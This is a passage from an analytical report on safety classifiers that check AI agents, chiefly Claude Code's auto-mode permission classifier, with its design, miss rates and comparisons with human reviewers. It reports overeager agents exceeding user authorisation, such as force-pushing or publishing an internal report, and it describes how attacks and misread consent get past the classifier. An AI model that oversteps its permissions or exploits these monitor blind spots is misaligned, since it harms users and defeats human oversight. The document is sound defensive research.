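| ShieldGemma | An open general-purpose model, by its name Google's Gemma |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 |
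| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss |
| Shieldstral | Ministral 3B |

The last two rows come from the guards' own reports, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) and *Shieldstral* (2026). Jiao and colleagues name the base models of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, but say only that ShieldGemma was fine-tuned from an open general-purpose model. A developer who runs Qwen3 as an assistant and checks it with Qwen3Guard is therefore using two models with a common origin.

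Fine-tuning a model as a guard can change its verdicts a lot without making it harder to mislead. When OpenAI asked its models to apply several content policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right about every policy for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from. In another test, a user tried to make the model write a phrase that the system's instructions forbade. The larger guard resisted 73% of the time and its base model 78%, while the smaller guard resisted 51% of the time and its base model 64%. OpenAI ran this test on the guards as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the results don't measure how often the text a guard is judging could sway its verdict.

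The amount of fine-tuning also varies widely. Shieldstral was fine-tuned on about 54.1 million samples, though many pair the same text with a different question. That is far more than the widely used open guards had, so Shieldstral may depend less on its base model than they do. But its developers used another language model to check the labels and dropped samples where that model disagreed with the label. This removes wrong labels, but it may also remove the harmful texts that language models tend to misjudge.

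### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them closely. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic launched a mode in which a Claude model approves or blocks actions in the user's place (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

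Claude Code allows file reads and searches without running this classifier. It also skips the classifier for edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review them through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding.

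The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results that tools return. In the opening coding example, the classifier would read the programmer's request to free up space and the command to delete the uploads directory. It would not read the planted note about nightly backups, or any assurance from the agent that the directory was only a cache.

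Anthropic removed the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving a bad action. It also removed tool results because hostile instructions usually enter through them, in web pages or files. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. An attacker must therefore get past the scanner and steer the agent into an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's text. The design is meant to make failures less correlated by reducing the context that the agent and classifier share, and it doesn't require them to have different weights. It also avoids presenting the action as the classifier's own, the condition that produced self-attribution bias.

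When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse than without them on a collection of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The size of the drop isn't public. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. Only the agent's influence would be contextual bias, and the comparison can't separate it from the difficulty of reading a longer transcript. A test that added irrelevant text of the same length instead would have helped to separate them.

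### Test results and misread consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company, and on real overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed.

| Classifier | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
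|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is close to a conditional miss rate, because in all 52 cases the agent had already gone wrong in a real session. The 0.4% figure, like the refusal rates for *Constitutional Classifiers++* on live traffic, covers ordinary work, so it can't show how often the agent and classifier fail together.

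The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The collection is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same collection, which may make its miss rate look lower than it would be on new cases.

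A blocked agent can try again, but Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. However, attempts at the same goal are unlikely to be independent, and the agent is instructed to look for a safer route.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes awaiting review, and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier treats the request as permission to force-push, although the user never mentioned it. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

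This is a contextual bias if the remark doesn't authorise the action. Another of Anthropic's tests supports this reading. A version of the classifier that received only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to recognise real permission, even though they also mislead it.

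The agent may have misread the same remark. If so, the shared text could explain why both failed, and a model from another family or a person in a hurry might make the same mistake. Anthropic did not report testing the 52 cases on classifiers from other families.

Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its more recent documentation, *Permission modes*, describes stricter rules for consent. The user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and an approval normally covers one action. These rules directly address the most common miss, but Anthropic's later test results don't include a new miss rate for the 52 cases.

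### Misleading context that remains

Even when the agent's messages and tool results are removed from the classifier's input, both models still read some of the same text. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic says these instructions steer both the agent and the classifier. This helps when the file contains a rule such as "never force push", but a mistaken or malicious line could mislead both. Anthropic guards against part of this problem by not loading the classifier's own allow and block rules from a project's settings files, because a downloaded project's settings could otherwise grant it permissions.

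The user's messages influence the classifier most. *Ajar* (2026) tested how auto mode responds to individual tool calls. In the main test, the instruction to make a call was in the agent's system prompt. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Much of this is intended, because an explicit request from the user is supposed to override most of the classifier's rules. But it also means the protection depends on the user's turn containing only what the user wanted to say.

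When Claude Code delegates part of a task to another agent, the instructions written by the first agent take the place of the user's message. Whatever that agent asked for would then look fully authorised to the classifier. Anthropic addresses this by checking the instructions at delegation, when the classifier can still compare them with what the user said.

The classifier can also lose context. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy until a review is finished, the classifier enforces this by rereading the message each time it checks an action. The message may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, and the classifier may then allow the deployment. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

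### Evidence the classifier doesn't receive

A classifier that reads so little of the conversation can miss harm that the command itself doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which auto mode allowed a command that was exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables.

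The paper's own system runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives the approving model a report of what changed. In the database example, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of the command's effects. Such reports give a classifier more evidence without exposing it to the agent's account of what the command does.

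Anthropic's Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself before running a command that could discard it, and gives the result to the classifier. It also blocks some deletion commands whose target depends on earlier tool output, because the classifier can't determine what they would delete. The agent can retry with the exact path written out.

More context also helped in an outside test. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by telling the classifier more about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version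 had caught. The source of the context seems to matter more than the amount. Facts that the surrounding program has checked can improve a verdict, but claims by the agent or an attacker can corrupt it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately difficult scenarios in which it was unclear how much the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because these scenarios concentrate on the consent problem that the classifier handles worst.

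The 81% also includes actions that the classifier never judged. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that auto mode allows automatically. An agent that can't do something through a shell command may achieve the same effect by editing a file. These misses result from the rules about what to check, so changing the classifier or the base model wouldn't prevent them.

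### Comparison with human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

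Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They missed 110 of the same commands, which gives an error correlation of about 0.09. Auto mode missed 12.1% of the commands that testers had approved, only slightly more than its overall rate of 11.0%. A person and a language model share no weights, and here they mostly seem to have failed for different reasons. But both are checkers, so this figure can't be used as an estimate of the correlation between a generator's errors and its classifier's.

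The testers also showed a contextual bias that auto mode did not. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The 89% is no better than the 83% from the 52 cases as an estimate of how often auto mode catches the agent's real mistakes, because someone planted the commands rather than the agent choosing them. Nothing in the conversation led up to them, so a user's remark was less likely to look like permission. They were also clearly dangerous, while an overeager action usually looks like a reasonable way to finish the job. The test measures how well each reviewer notices an obvious danger, not how often the classifier repeats the agent's misjudgement.

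The comparison may also be unfair to human reviewers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a bad command would not have harmed them. Still, Anthropic reports that ordinary users reject only 3% of permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most permission requests are harmless, but the gap is consistent with people paying little attention to them.

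Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The comparison could be misleading if the two modes lead to different kinds of sessions being flagged. A model graded the harm, and if it misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, some of the classifier's misses would not appear in the results.

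### Whether the agent can be its own classifier

At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's documentation now gives Sonnet 5 as the default. Anthropic lists newer models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, among the standard choices for the agent on its own service. With these settings, the agent and classifier have separate weights but come from the same model family.

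The classifier and the agent can also be the same model. A user can run the agent on Sonnet 5, which the classifier normally uses, and if Sonnet 5 is unavailable to the classifier, Claude Code usually falls back to the agent's model. Anthropic also said in the September 2026 version of the documentation that the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when the agent did. Users of recent versions can choose another model for the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and the documentation does not specify which model gives those verdicts. Its description of the reduced input applies to the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends.

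When the classifier and the agent are the same model, auto mode has that model review its own work in a fresh conversation. This format worked well in the coding experiments by Khullar and colleagues. However, Anthropic's published miss rates don't separate sessions that use one model from sessions that use two. Comparing these sessions would help show whether sharing weights makes the classifier more likely to miss the agent's mistakes, provided the agents in both groups made similar mistakes.

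The coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, uses the agent's own model as its classifier unless the user chooses another, according to LangChain's *AUTO_CLASSIFIER_MODEL*. If the chosen model isn't available, the system blocks the actions under review and eventually asks the user, instead of switching back to the agent's model.

### Reported joint failures

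McCauley and Schulz (2025) claimed that an attacker could mislead both the generator and the model judging it in OpenAI's Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks. They made the claim in *Same Model, Different Hat*, an October post for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems. The post includes no response from OpenAI. They blame the use of the same type of model in both roles, but they report no test with a judge from another model family. Their examples show that joint failure is possible, but not that a common origin caused it or how often it happens.

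Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on 26 August 2026. It got past both auto mode and the agent, which was running on Claude Opus 5. The attack succeeded in three of five runs in each of two configurations and in four of five in a third. Rehberger cautioned that such small samples don't give a general success rate. The result does show that an agent and its classifier can still fail together when tool results are withheld from the classifier.

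This contrasts with an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, which their designers had optimised against an older Claude model. If we count each scenario once, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Attacks designed for the current system may succeed much more often.

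The evaluation is also a weak test of the classifier. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts out of 2,160 if each model faced the full set. The classifier therefore had almost no attacks to catch that would otherwise have succeeded, and it could have missed a large share of them without affecting the result.

The same evaluation is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. If the same share of attacks would have succeeded in both settings without a reviewer, the reviewer missed about 31% of those attacks. This estimate is rough because the runs were separate. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Willison (2026) welcomed the results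 for Claude but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Why public incidents cannot give a rate

Public incidents show some of the harmful actions that a classifier missed, but not how many the generator attempted. Suppose ten misses become public in a year. If the generator attempted 50 harmful actions, the classifier missed at least 20% of them, but if it attempted 5,000, the known misses are only 0.2%. Outsiders usually can't tell which number is closer, because blocked actions cause no visible damage and companies seldom publish how many they blocked.

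The published cases are also subject to selection bias. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to post an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. Each came to light because the classifier blocked it. When the generator and the classifier both treat a harmful action as routine, no block is recorded, and the action might come to light only when someone discovers a missing file or a leaked password. Security researchers introduce the opposite bias, since they search for attacks that work and publish those.

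Even with a complete list of cases where the generator and classifier both failed, investigators could not tell whether shared weights or shared context caused the failures. They would also need to replay each conversation with a different classifier and without the misleading text.
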